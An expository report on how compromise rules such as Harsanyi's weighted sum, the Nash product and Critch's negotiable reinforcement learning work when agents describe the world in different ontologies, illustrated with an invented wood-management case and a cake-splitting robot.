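# Compromise between agents whose goals are defined over different world ontologies

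## Why ordinary compromise assumes a shared description of the world

When parties with different goals have to act together, a compromise rule chooses one course of action based on all their goals. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules since the 1950s, and AI researchers have borrowed them for machines that negotiate with one another or act on behalf of many people. The rules use different standards of fairness, but they all start from a list of possible outcomes that every party can understand. The parties agree about what is on the list, even if they rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

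Two sides trying to compromise sometimes lack the shared list of possible outcomes that the standard rules use. People describe their surroundings in everyday categories such as a friend, a promise or an old wood. A machine may describe the same surroundings through features it has learned from data, which may not match any human word. If each side states its goals in its own categories, it isn't obvious what they would be compromising over.

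### Ontologies and utility functions

In this report, an agent's *ontology* is the set of objects, categories and variables it uses to describe the world. Its *state space* is the set of all world states it can distinguish using that ontology. If an ontology contains only two yes-or-no variables, its state space has four states, and any two situations that match on both variables are the same state for that agent. A *utility function* assigns each state in the agent's own state space a number for how good it is.

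A utility function is a map U: S → ℝ, so it is defined only on S. A description from another ontology has no utility under U, rather than a low utility or a utility of zero, just as the number seven has no capital.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers a single agent whose ontology changes. Suppose programmers give an agent that uses classical physics the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. They can easily define this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no reference to atoms. The old goal would no longer determine which of the new states are good, and the agent could not plan until this was resolved. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. He considers avoiding it by defining goals over the agent's raw sensory inputs, which stay the same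 when the theory changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and sensory inputs are only a proxy for those effects.

De Blanc's agent changes its ontology over time. Two parties who hold different ontologies at the same time are in much the same position, because neither party's utility function is defined over the states in the other's ontology.

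Plans rarely have certain outcomes, so most of this literature uses the kind of utility function that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. It assigns a lottery the expected utility of its outcomes, so a half chance of x and a half chance of y has utility ½U(x) + ½U(y). Such a function carries more information than a ranking, but a party's preferences don't fix its unit or its zero. If U represents those preferences, then so does aU + b for any positive a and any b.

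### The weighted sum

The simplest compromise rule multiplies each party's utility by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. Adding can look arbitrary, since the rule could instead multiply the utilities or consider only whoever does worst. The best-known justification for adding is a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

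Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem in its modern form. Suppose that every individual ranks lotteries over social outcomes in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern require. Suppose that an observer who judges on behalf of the group does so too. And suppose that the observer respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if some prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. Then for every lottery p the observer's utility must have the form

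W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

with positive weights a₁ to aₙ. In plain words, anyone who is consistent about risk and never overrules a unanimous group is already using a weighted sum, whether or not they know it.

Each lottery has a list of utilities, one for each of the n individuals. If two lotteries have the same list, every individual is indifferent between them, so the observer must be indifferent too. The observer's utility therefore depends only on the list. Mixing two lotteries averages the individuals' utilities and the observer's utility in the same proportions, so the observer's utility must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with fixed weights.

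The theorem puts few constraints on the weights, which need not be equal or unique. For example, weight can be shifted between two individuals with identical utilities without changing any verdict. Respect for unanimous indifference alone would even allow negative weights, and Harsanyi noted that ruling these out takes a further postulate.

The letter p is the important part of the formula for compromise between different ontologies. It stands for the same lottery in every term, so every utility function must assign values to the same outcomes. Greaves makes this requirement explicit in setting up the theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, where outcomes are to be specific enough to settle everything that matters to any individual's well-being. This is demanding because it requires one description of the world, rich enough for all parties at once,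 before the theorem begins. The unanimity condition also depends on this shared description, since people can only be unanimous about two options if they are considering the same two options.

Harsanyi was following custom in assuming a shared description of outcomes. Mongin and Pivato observe that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting is most naturally read as assuming that individuals are certain of the alternatives and agree on their description, and that the classical theorems of welfare economics likewise assume that buyers and sellers agree on what they trade. The same assumption appears in writing about AI. The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies Harsanyi's theorem to a hypothetical AI that acts for all of humanity, and concludes that such an AI would maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. That follows if the theorem's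 conditions hold, but the AI would still need a description of outcomes on which every person's utility function is defined, and the theorem takes that description as given.

### The Nash product

The main alternative to the weighted sum comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and who each get a fixed amount if they fail to agree. He set each person's utility for the no-agreement outcome to zero. The Nash product rule then picks the agreement with the highest product of the two gains.

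Nash derived the product from a few conditions. The solution should be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other available agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other. It should treat the parties alike when their situations are alike. And if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they should still choose it when other agreements are removed from the set. Nash's solution doesn't require comparing the two parties' units, because doubling one party's scale doubles every product and so doesn't change which agreement has the largest one.

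Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash lists what each object is worth to each man. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and gets everything of Jack's but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, so the product is 60.

The shared description is easy to miss because it appears only as the left-hand column of the table. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but both of their descriptions of the world include the same pen.

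Nash's mathematics requires a little less than this. He defines each man's utility over that man's own half of a paired expectation, so Bill's function applies only to what Bill expects. Bill and Jack must share a set of available agreements, but they don't need a common vocabulary for the results. However, Nash also assumes that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes and preferences. It is hard to see how Jack could know Bill's preferences if he could not understand the outcomes Bill was scoring.

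### The ordinary case

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) applied this kind of theory to machines built by different designers for different purposes. Their definitions begin with the shared description, a set S of all possible world states. They then add a list of agents, a set of joint plans that each move the world from one state to another, and a cost for each agent's role in each plan. An agent's goal is the subset of S containing the final states it would accept. A deal between two agents is a joint plan that brings the world into the overlap of their goals, G₁ ∩ G₂, possibly with a lottery over who does which part of the work.

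The overlap determines the type of encounter. In a cooperative encounter, both agents do better together than either would alone. In a compromise, each agent would rather be alone in the world, but both prefer some deals to leaving things as they are. In a conflict, no deal is acceptable to both.

One of their compromises starts with a white block in slot 1 of a table, a black block in slot 2, and two gray blocks in slot 3. The first agent wants the white block at slot 2 but not directly on the table, and the second wants the black block at slot 1, also not directly on the table. Either agent alone could reach its goal in two operations by using the other's block as a base. To satisfy both goals, they have to bring over the gray blocks, which takes eight operations in all, divided into a role of six and a role of two. Suppose the first agent's goal is worth three operations to it and the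 second agent's goal is worth six. The goals are then worth nine operations together, one more than the job takes, so the agents have a benefit of one operation to share. Maximizing the Nash product splits it evenly, through a lottery that gives the first agent the two-operation role with probability 7/8, and each agent has an expected gain of half an operation.

All of this works because both goals are subsets of the same state space S. If the agents' goals were subsets of different state spaces, they would have no members in common, because their members would be different kinds of thing. The definitions would then put the agents in conflict even if an easy plan completely satisfied both, so the framework can't be used to distinguish a real conflict between goals from a difference in how the agents describe the world.

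### Values, facts and concepts

The two agents at the table share a picture of where the blocks are but want them in different places, so they disagree about values. The weighted sum and the Nash product are meant to handle this kind of disagreement.

Parties can also disagree about facts by assigning different probabilities to the same states. Harsanyi's theorem already fails when people differ in both probabilities and utilities, as Mongin and Pivato explain, but the parties can at least say what they disagree about and could bet on it.

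Two agents can make nearly the same predictions and still disagree about *concepts*. The essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice and Bob both watch a stream of numbers. Alice thinks of them as rolls of a single biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large, messy neural network. They would offer roughly the same odds on any bet they tried to set up. Yet Alice's model contains the bias of the die, and Bob's may contain nothing that anyone would recognise as a bias without close study. The bias is a *latent variable*, a quantity in an agent's model that the agent does not observe but that explains what it does observe.

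The difference would hardly matter if Alice and Bob only wanted to forecast numbers, but it matters for their goals because, according to the essay, human goals take latent variables as their inputs. People cared about their friends and about trees long before anyone knew that both consist of quantum fields. If Alice's utility function takes the bias as its input, Bob can accept every forecast she makes and still have no idea how well a plan scores on that function, unless he finds a way to map her model onto his. More data about the numbers won't help him, because he and Alice already agree about the numbers.

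### The wood example

In an invented case, the wood example, a village and an automated monitoring system must jointly choose a plan for a wood. Here, a *plan* means an action or policy that the parties can identify without describing its outcome, for example as "the second option on the sheet". The three plans are called "clear", "keep" and "thin".

The villagers count as one party. They give 4 points if the wood is old and 6 points if a particular grove inside it survives, so their utilities run from 0 to 10. The monitoring system's utility function scores only canopy class and cost, and its ontology has no variable for the grove.

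Clearing the wood leaves young wood and no grove, keeping it leaves old wood with the grove intact, and thinning it leaves old wood but no grove. The table gives each party's *own-terms evaluation* of each plan, which is the plan's score under that party's own ontology, beliefs and utility function. The sum gives both parties equal weight, and the product assumes that each party gets zero if they fail to agree.

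| Plan | Result in the villagers' terms | System | Villagers | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Young wood, no grove | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep | Old wood, grove | 6 | 10 | 16 | 60 |
| Thin | Old wood, no grove | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 |

Both rules choose "keep". Pareto optimality alone would not have settled the choice, since all three plans are Pareto optimal. The result is fairly robust, since the weighted sum chooses "keep" as long as the villagers' weight is more than two fifths of the system's. No positive weights would make the weighted sum choose "thin", because a lottery with a three-quarters chance of "keep" and a one-quarter chance of "clear" gives the system the same 7 points on average and gives the villagers 7.5 instead of 4.

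Canopy class shows whether the wood is old, so the system's features track the villagers' first 4 points perfectly. They don't track the other 6 at all, because in past records the grove survived half the time whatever the features showed. The two parties may therefore agree on every fact that both can state. They differ in values and also in concepts, since the villagers care most about something for which the system has no variable.

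### What the shared scale assumes

The sums in the table only make sense if a point on the villagers' scale is worth the same as a point on the system's. The example assumes this, but nothing in either party's preferences supports it, and the result depends on it. Multiplying the system's scores by three changes none of its preferences, but the sums become 30 for "clear", 28 for "keep" and 25 for "thin", so clearing the wood now has the highest weighted sum.

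Mongin and Pivato mention a family of rules that rescale every party's utility to run from 0 to 1. Applied to these three plans, that gives the system 1 for "clear", 0 for "keep" and 0.25 for "thin", and gives the villagers 0, 1 and 0.4. "Clear" and "keep" then tie. This seemingly neutral rescaling gives a different answer from the stipulated scales, and it isn't clear what would make either choice of scales correct.

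The Nash product avoids the problem of units but depends on the no-agreement point. If the system could get 6 points without an agreement, it would gain nothing from "keep", and the product would be highest for "thin", with gains of 1 and 4.

Theorists in this area know that comparability is an assumption. Greaves notes that utilities derived separately from each person's preferences provide no standard for comparing people, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein list a way to convert utilities into common units among their simplifying assumptions. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, was more optimistic than most. He agreed that nobody can add utilities in different units, but noted that addition requires only differences in utility to be comparable, not absolute levels. He thought people could make such comparisons, imperfectly, because the same psychological laws shape everyone's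 utility function and only the personal details vary. He expected significant errors where cultural and social backgrounds differ widely, and wondered whether comparison might fail altogether when one person greatly enjoys an art form and another is indifferent to it.

Harsanyi's argument is of little help with the monitoring system, because the villagers and the system have no common psychology from which to estimate how many grove points a canopy point is worth. Fixing the scales by stipulation is still useful, because any change in the chosen plan must then come from the change in description.

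The own-terms figures also require an evaluator who can apply the villagers' utility function to a world described in the villagers' words, and real parties may not have one. If the only available descriptions of outcomes were the system's, in canopy classes and costs, the villagers' goal would have to be rewritten to fit them. Would the two rules still choose "keep"?

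## Compromising over plans without a shared description of outcomes

The villagers' goal needs rewriting only if somebody else has to apply it. The villagers could instead read the three options on the sheet, predict in their own words what each would do to the wood, and give each option a score. The system could do the same using its canopy classes and costs. The weighted sum and the Nash product use only these scores, so both rules would still choose "keep", and neither party would have to understand how the other chose them.

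*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a formal model in which agents can compromise over plans without a shared description of outcomes. Two parties, such as two nations or a couple buying a household robot, consider building one machine to act for both of them. Critch asks how the machine must behave so that no alternative would be better for both. The parties differ in their utilities and in their beliefs about how the world works, but he doesn't discuss parties with different ontologies. His definitions leave room for such parties, though applying the model to them is an inference.

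### Compatible models

Critch represents each party's view of the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps and sees the world only through imperfect observations. Party j's model has seven parts:

- Sⱼ, the states the party thinks the world can be in
- A, the actions the machine can take
- Tⱼ, the party's probabilities for how each action changes the state
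- Uⱼ, the party's utility function, which scores whole sequences of states
- O, the observations the machine can receive
- Ωⱼ, the party's probabilities for each observation in each state
- n, the number of steps

Critch calls two models *compatible* if they have the same actions A, the same observations O and the same number of steps n, so only these symbols lack the subscript j. Any plan for one model is then also a plan for the other, because a plan is a rule that picks each action based on earlier actions and observations. The sets of states, S₁ and S₂, need not share any members, and nobody needs to know which state in one corresponds to which state in the other.

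In own-terms evaluation, party j scores a plan π by its expected utility, Eⱼ[Uⱼ; π], using its own states, probabilities and utility function. In the wood example, the villagers' state space has four states (young or old wood, with or without the grove), and the system's has one state for each combination of canopy class and cost. The three actions are those listed on the sheet. There is one step and nothing to observe before it, so the two models are compatible.

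### Why a weighted sum comes back

Critch counts a plan as Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for both parties, which is slightly weaker than the usual definition. He then proves that a plan is Pareto optimal, in his sense, exactly when there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and together equal to one, for which the plan maximises

w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π].

The proof is geometric. Each plan is a point on a graph, with party 1's score on the horizontal axis and party 2's on the vertical. The parties may also toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two plans, and the score of this mixture lies on the straight line between the two points. The available points therefore fill a convex polygon, one without dents. A plan is Pareto optimal if its point lies on the upper right boundary. Through any point on that boundary, we can draw a straight line with the whole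 polygon on one side, and the slope of the line gives the two weights. Conversely, a plan that maximises the weighted sum must be Pareto optimal, because a plan better for both parties would have a higher sum.

In the wood example, "thin" is no longer Pareto optimal if the parties can choose a plan by lottery, because some lotteries between "keep" and "clear" are better for both.

Critch's formula looks like Harsanyi's but doesn't require a shared set of outcomes. Each agent's expectation uses that agent's own beliefs and state space, and the two terms being added share only π.

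Pareto optimality doesn't determine the weights. As Critch points out, a machine that served party 1 and ignored party 2 would be Pareto optimal, but nobody would expect two nations to agree to it. The parties still have to bargain over the weights or use another rule to pick a point on the Pareto boundary. They could maximize the Nash product, which requires only the parties' scores and what each would get without an agreement.

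### Two state spaces side by side

To find out how the machine behaves over time, Critch combines the two models into one. Suppose that before anything happens, a hidden coin lands on 1 with probability w₁ or on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on 1, the world follows party 1's model and party 1's utility function gives the score. If it lands on 2, party 2's model and utility function are used instead. The states of the combined model are the pairs (1, s) with s in S₁ and the pairs (2, s) with s in S₂. No action leads from a state with one label to a state with the other.

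The combined model for the wood would contain the villagers' state "old wood, no grove" and, separately, the system's state for a certain canopy class at a certain cost. It would have no state that joined the two, and nothing in the construction would translate states in one state space into states in the other.

The expected utility of a plan in the combined model is w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π], the same weighted sum as before. The Pareto optimal plans are therefore the best plans for a single, rather artificial decision problem, so Critch can use the ordinary theory of such problems to study them.

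### How the weights change

A machine that solves the combined problem will learn about the hidden coin from what it observes. Write Pⱼ(o | do(a)) for the probability that party j's model gives to the observations o if the machine takes the actions a. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on j is then proportional to wⱼPⱼ(o | do(a)). So at each step the machine must choose the action that maximises

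w₁P₁(o | do(a))·E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o | do(a))·E₂[U₂],

where each party works out its expectation from the record so far and the action under consideration, on the assumption that the machine will keep choosing in this way. Critch proves that a plan is Pareto optimal if and only if it satisfies this condition at every step for some pair of starting weights.

In effect, each party starts with its bargained weight, and each new observation multiplies that weight by the probability the party gave to that observation. If the parties have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case. The weights also do not change if there is only one decision and nothing to observe beforehand, as with the sheet of options for the wood.

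### The cake

Critch illustrates the changing weights with a cake example that also appears in Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). Alice and Bob own a robot that will give one of them a whole cake or split it evenly. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the robot will see a red cake and a 10 percent chance that it will see a green one. Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

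Alice and Bob could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each of them 20. Or they could tell it to give Alice everything if the cake looks red and Bob everything if it looks green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this bet, so both prefer it to the even split.

The recursion leads to the bet as well. If the starting weights are equal, a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and a green cake does the opposite. The robot then compares these sums:

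| Robot's action | If the cake is red | If the cake is green |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Half each | 18 + 2 = 20 | 2 + 18 = 20 |
| All to Bob | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

The starting weights don't have to be equal. The bet is best whenever Alice starts with more than 2/11 and less than 9/11 of the total weight.

A robot with fixed weights can't reproduce the bet. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its color. If her weight is below one third, Bob always gets the whole cake. Between those values, the robot always splits it. At exactly one third, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could use the color to break the tie, but Alice would still expect at most 20. At exactly two thirds, the same is true with Alice and Bob swapped. Critch and Russell conclude that any robot with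 fixed weights is strictly worse than the bet for at least one of the two.

Alice and Bob share a description of the cake here, but the calculation would still work if Alice thought of it as a dessert and Bob as a quantity of starch, because the robot never compares their reasons for wanting it. The robot needs only the three actions, the two color readings and each party's numbers.

### A machine with two principals on a frozen lake

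Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind. It moves one square at a time across a grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach a square marked 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach a square marked 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighboring square. The agent always sees where it is. Desai and colleagues computed a policy for the combined problem and ran it in each principal's version of the world.

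When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's by 0.8, so eight successes reduced it to about 17 percent of its original value. The agent then turned around and went to goal 1. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given a failure zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

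The researchers also examined whether the losing principal would be tempted to abandon the agreement. At each point along the two paths, they ran 100 simulations in the losing principal's own version of the world and averaged the rewards. Principal 2 expected to do well until the agent turned, when its expectations dropped sharply. Principal 1 knew after a single slip that the agent would never reach its goal. An agreement that both sides welcomed at the start can therefore become worthless, by one side's own estimate, partway through, and nothing in the model prevents that side from leaving.

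This is weak evidence even for what it tests. It consists mainly of two runs in one very small environment, and a referee complained in the reviews that NIPS (2018) published that the agent could see everything, although the theory is about partial observation. The evidence is even weaker for compromise between ontologies, because both principals describe the lake as the same grid of squares and disagree only about how slippery it is. Nobody seems to have run the experiment yet with principals whose state spaces differ.

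### The better predictor wins more than the forecast

Under the recursion, the machine gives more weight to the goals of whichever party has predicted best, as well as to its forecasts. Relying on the better forecasts makes sense, but Critch admits that favoring the goals is a little counterintuitive. He says the machine seems to treat moral questions as if observation could settle them, since it acts as though one of the two parties has both the facts and the utility function right. He calls the hidden coin a fiction and defends the behavior by arguing that both parties would want it in advance. Each expects its own predictions to come true, so each expects the weights to move in its favor.

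The defense is reasonable for Alice and Bob, who understand what they are betting on. It is weaker when the observations come in a form that only one party normally uses. Suppose the village and the system delay their decision until the system's sensors have sent ten canopy readings, and the readings don't change how either party scores the three plans. The system was built to predict such readings, and the villagers have never thought about them. If the system gives each reading a probability 12 percent higher than the villagers do, its weight after ten readings is a little over three times theirs. The weighted sum favors "keep" only while that ratio is below two and a half, so the machine now clears the wood. The villagers lose the grove because they were worse at predicting canopy readings, even though the readings carry no information about the grove.

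A party that fears this can insist on fixed weights. In the cake example, at least one of them would then expect 7 points less utility by their own estimate, and both would if they split the cake. Many people might accept that loss. Another of the NIPS referees doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that is unfair to them.

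### What the parties still have to share

Compatible models require a small shared vocabulary. A plan specifies what the machine should do after each possible series of observations, so both parties must recognise the same actions and observations. This is much less than a shared description of outcomes. Numbered options or buttons on a control panel would be enough for the actions, and an agreed sensor could supply the observations.

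However, a party can recognise a plan without knowing what it will do. Each party has to work out how "option three" affects the things it cares about, and the other party may be unable to help. Thinning the wood destroys the grove. If the villagers wrongly believed that it would spare the grove, they would give "thin" a score of 10 instead of 4. The sum for "thin" would rise to 17 and the product to 70, and both rules would choose it over "keep". The villagers would then end up with 4 points instead of 10. The system couldn't warn them, since it has no variable for the grove. Leaving each party to translate plans into its own terms avoids translation between the parties, but it means that each party has to rely entirely on its own forecast.

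Critch also assumes that the parties have *common knowledge* of one another's beliefs. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and neither wants to revise its beliefs further. He rightly calls this assumption critical. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should treat his opinion as evidence, and she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

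Parties with different ontologies can't meet this condition literally, because the villagers can't know the system's beliefs about states they have no words for. They could meet a reduced version of it. To apply the recursion, the machine needs from each party only the probability it gives to each series of observations and its expected score for each action, and neither number mentions a state. But a bare number is poor evidence. If the system reports a low score for a plan, the villagers can't tell whether the system has noticed a danger that would matter to them or has merely seen a higher cost. The parties may stop revising their beliefs only because neither knows what to make of the other's numbers. (They may also misreport the numbers, which is a separate problem.)

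### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Both Alice and Bob prefer the bet, and Critch's approach treats that as sufficient reason to carry it out. Several economists and philosophers disagree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each gets a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses, which means dying. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At 85 percent, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to each man, so both prefer it to going home. But they can't both be right, because the duel is worth fighting only for a man whose chance of winning is above five sixths, and their chances can't both be that high. Whoever wins, the two utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if there is no duel.

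In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement *spurious unanimity* when people prefer the same thing but disagree on the reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end the country's old way of life. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an outside organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a case for building the bridge, because an observer who judges on behalf of the group has to take his reasons from the individuals' reasons, and here those conflict.

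The cake bet is the same kind of case as the duel. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose that unanimous preference should count only if some single belief could justify the choice for everyone. Alice should prefer the bet to an even split only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so no single belief justifies the bet for both. Once the robot has seen the cake, one of them has 30 and the other has nothing, whereas an even split would have given them 40 in total.

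Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society can't cite the duellists' agreement as a reason to approve of the duel. They don't claim that the duel should be stopped, and one may still hold that Alice and Bob are adults who may bet if they like. This limit on what agreement can justify matters more for a shared machine than for a private bet, because the machine's designers would cite the parties' agreement to justify everything it does.

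If the villagers like a plan because of the grove and the system likes it because of its cost, their unanimity is spurious under Mongin's definition, read literally. So is nearly every agreement between parties who describe the world differently. But his argument applies less easily here than to the duellists, whose reasons contradict each other. A belief about the grove and a belief about cost may both be true, so it would be excessive to reject the agreement merely because the reasons differ.

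When two parties favor the same plan for different reasons, it is hard to tell whether those reasons contradict each other. The villagers might favor a plan because they expect the wood to stay undisturbed, while the system might favor it because it expects heavy machinery to get through cheaply. If each party states its reasons only in its own vocabulary, neither will discover the contradiction. Looking for a single belief that would justify both preferences doesn't help, because such a belief has to be about states that both parties can describe.

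### Why beliefs and values resist joint aggregation

In 1995 Mongin proved that respecting a group's unanimous preferences can conflict with Leonard Savage's axioms, under which a rational person acts as if maximising expected utility with their own probabilities. Suppose that every member of the group follows these axioms, and that an observer who judges for the group must follow them too. The conflict arises if the members differ enough in their beliefs and utilities. As Mongin summarises it, an observer who has to follow only unanimous strict preferences must copy the probabilities or utilities of one member, who becomes a kind of dictator. If the observer also has to follow unanimous indifference and near-unanimous preference, no observer can meet these requirements and still follow the axioms.

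Critch's machine avoids this result because it doesn't meet the first demand in the form Savage requires. Under Savage's axioms, the value of a consequence can't depend on which state of the world it occurs in. For the robot in the cake example, giving the whole cake to Alice is worth 27 if the cake is red and 3 if it is green, even though neither owner cares about the color. Anyone who thinks a group's decision-maker should meet Savage's standard will take this as a reason to reject either the machine or the kind of unanimity it follows.

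Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler weaken the unanimity condition. They call an option a *lottery* if everyone agrees on the probability of each possible outcome. Their *restricted Pareto* condition requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in it is. When people disagree about the probabilities, society may ignore their shared preference. The duel is not a lottery, because the duellists disagree about who will win.

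This condition holds if and only if society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. For example, suppose everyone gives an event a probability of one half, and society values two outcomes, x and y, differently. One option gives x if the event occurs and y if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. Both are lotteries and everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too, which is possible only if it also gives the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and his coauthors build on this step to derive the weighted sum of probabilities. The weighted sum of utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, applied to the lotteries.

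With equal weights, the robot should split the cake, which is the opposite of Critch's result. Society gives red a probability of one half and adds the two utilities, so the bet is worth 30 and the even split is worth 40.

### Agreed probabilities can mislead too

Restricting unanimity to agreed probabilities excludes the duel but allows a different mistake. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Suppose one ball in a hundred is white and both people draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives "even" a probability of 1 percent. An observer who knows how the urn works can tell from these answers that both drew white, so the total is certainly two, an even number.

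Both people give "even" a probability of 1 percent, so restricted Pareto requires society to do the same. But people may give an event the same probability only because each is missing what the other knows. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) raise this kind of objection in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, crediting it to earlier work by Mongin and Pivato, and call the problem *complementary ignorance*.

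Pivato and Tchouante's solution relies on events whose probabilities nearly everyone must agree on, whatever else they believe. For example, people may disagree about roughly where an unknown number between 0 and 1 lies, and therefore about its first decimal digit. But as long as their beliefs are spread fairly smoothly over the possible values, they will disagree less about the fifth digit and hardly at all about the twentieth, because each person will give all ten possible digits a probability very close to one tenth. People agree on the odds of a roulette wheel for a similar reason. Pivato and Tchouante call this *almost-objective uncertainty*. They require society to respect unanimity only for sequences of options that depend on later and later digits, and only for the preferences that people settle into as the sequence continues.

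That is enough to make society's utility function a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, and it places no constraint on society's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante regard this as an advantage, because combining values is an ethical question and combining beliefs is a question about evidence, and they see no reason why one theorem should cover both. They handle beliefs with a separate condition, which applies to options with only two possible outcomes, when everyone ranks those outcomes in the same order.

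Late digits of a measurement are also more practical to use, because it is enough to know that the parties' beliefs belong to some broad, well-behaved family. Applying restricted Pareto requires knowing which events have agreed probabilities, and therefore knowing everyone's beliefs precisely. The village and the system could use the far decimal places of a thermometer reading without asking what either believes about the weather.

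### Parties who suspend judgment

Mongin's theorem and the one by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler assume that each party has a single probability for each event. A party with no variable for the grove can hardly have a single probability that the grove will survive. Some economists represent that sort of ignorance by a set of probabilities, and Pivato and Tchouante's theorems allow for this. In one common version, an agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set, so the agent's preferences are incomplete, with some pairs of options left unranked.

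Unanimity and varied beliefs still conflict when each agent holds a set of probabilities, but Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) report that restricting the Pareto principle makes aggregation possible again. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) restates a 2016 theorem by the same group, in which society's utility is a weighted sum of individuals' utilities and every probability in society's set is a weighted sum of probabilities taken from the individuals' sets. This keeps society's set from being too wide. *Reservation of Judgment* also requires that, for every way of picking one probability from each individual's set, society's set contain some weighted sum of those picked. This keeps society from being much more definite than its members.

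The two conditions have different effects when applied to the wood, though applying them there is again an inference. Suppose one models the system's ignorance by letting its probability for the grove's survival be anything from 0 to 1, while the villagers are certain that "keep" preserves the grove. The 2016 theorem then hardly restricts society, because society may draw on the system's unlimited set. Under the 2025 condition, as long as the system's beliefs have some weight, society must allow for some probability below one, so the villagers' certainty doesn't carry over to the group. That seems a poor way to treat a system that is ignorant because it lacks the concept, and that has no evidence against the grove's survival and no opinion on it. Stating the problem in this form also requires someone to have first added the grove to the system's list of events.

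### When the parties share few events

The restricted Pareto condition was meant for people who disagree about the probabilities of events they can all describe. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's proof assumes that everyone shares one set of events and has beliefs fine-grained enough that, for any number between 0 and 1, they all assign exactly that probability to some event in the set. Two parties who share only a handful of observations may not have such an event for every probability. A coin, or Pivato and Tchouante's late digits, would provide them. But a coin only supplies agreed odds, and the condition also needs outcomes for the odds to apply to.

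If both parties must be able to describe the outcomes, restricted Pareto requires very little of the village and the system. Both can describe the wood's age, since canopy class reveals it, so the condition applies to lotteries over old and young wood. It doesn't cover the grove, which accounts for 6 of the villagers' 10 points. Society's belief about the grove also can't be an average of the two parties' beliefs, because only one party has any.

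The alternative is to treat the plans as the outcomes. Both parties can recognise "the machine carries out 'keep'" as a possible event, and they can use a coin to give it odds they agree on. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to lotteries over the three plans, so society's score for each plan must be a weighted sum of the scores the parties give it in their own terms. This recovers Critch's result for a single decision without assuming that the parties describe the wood in the same way.

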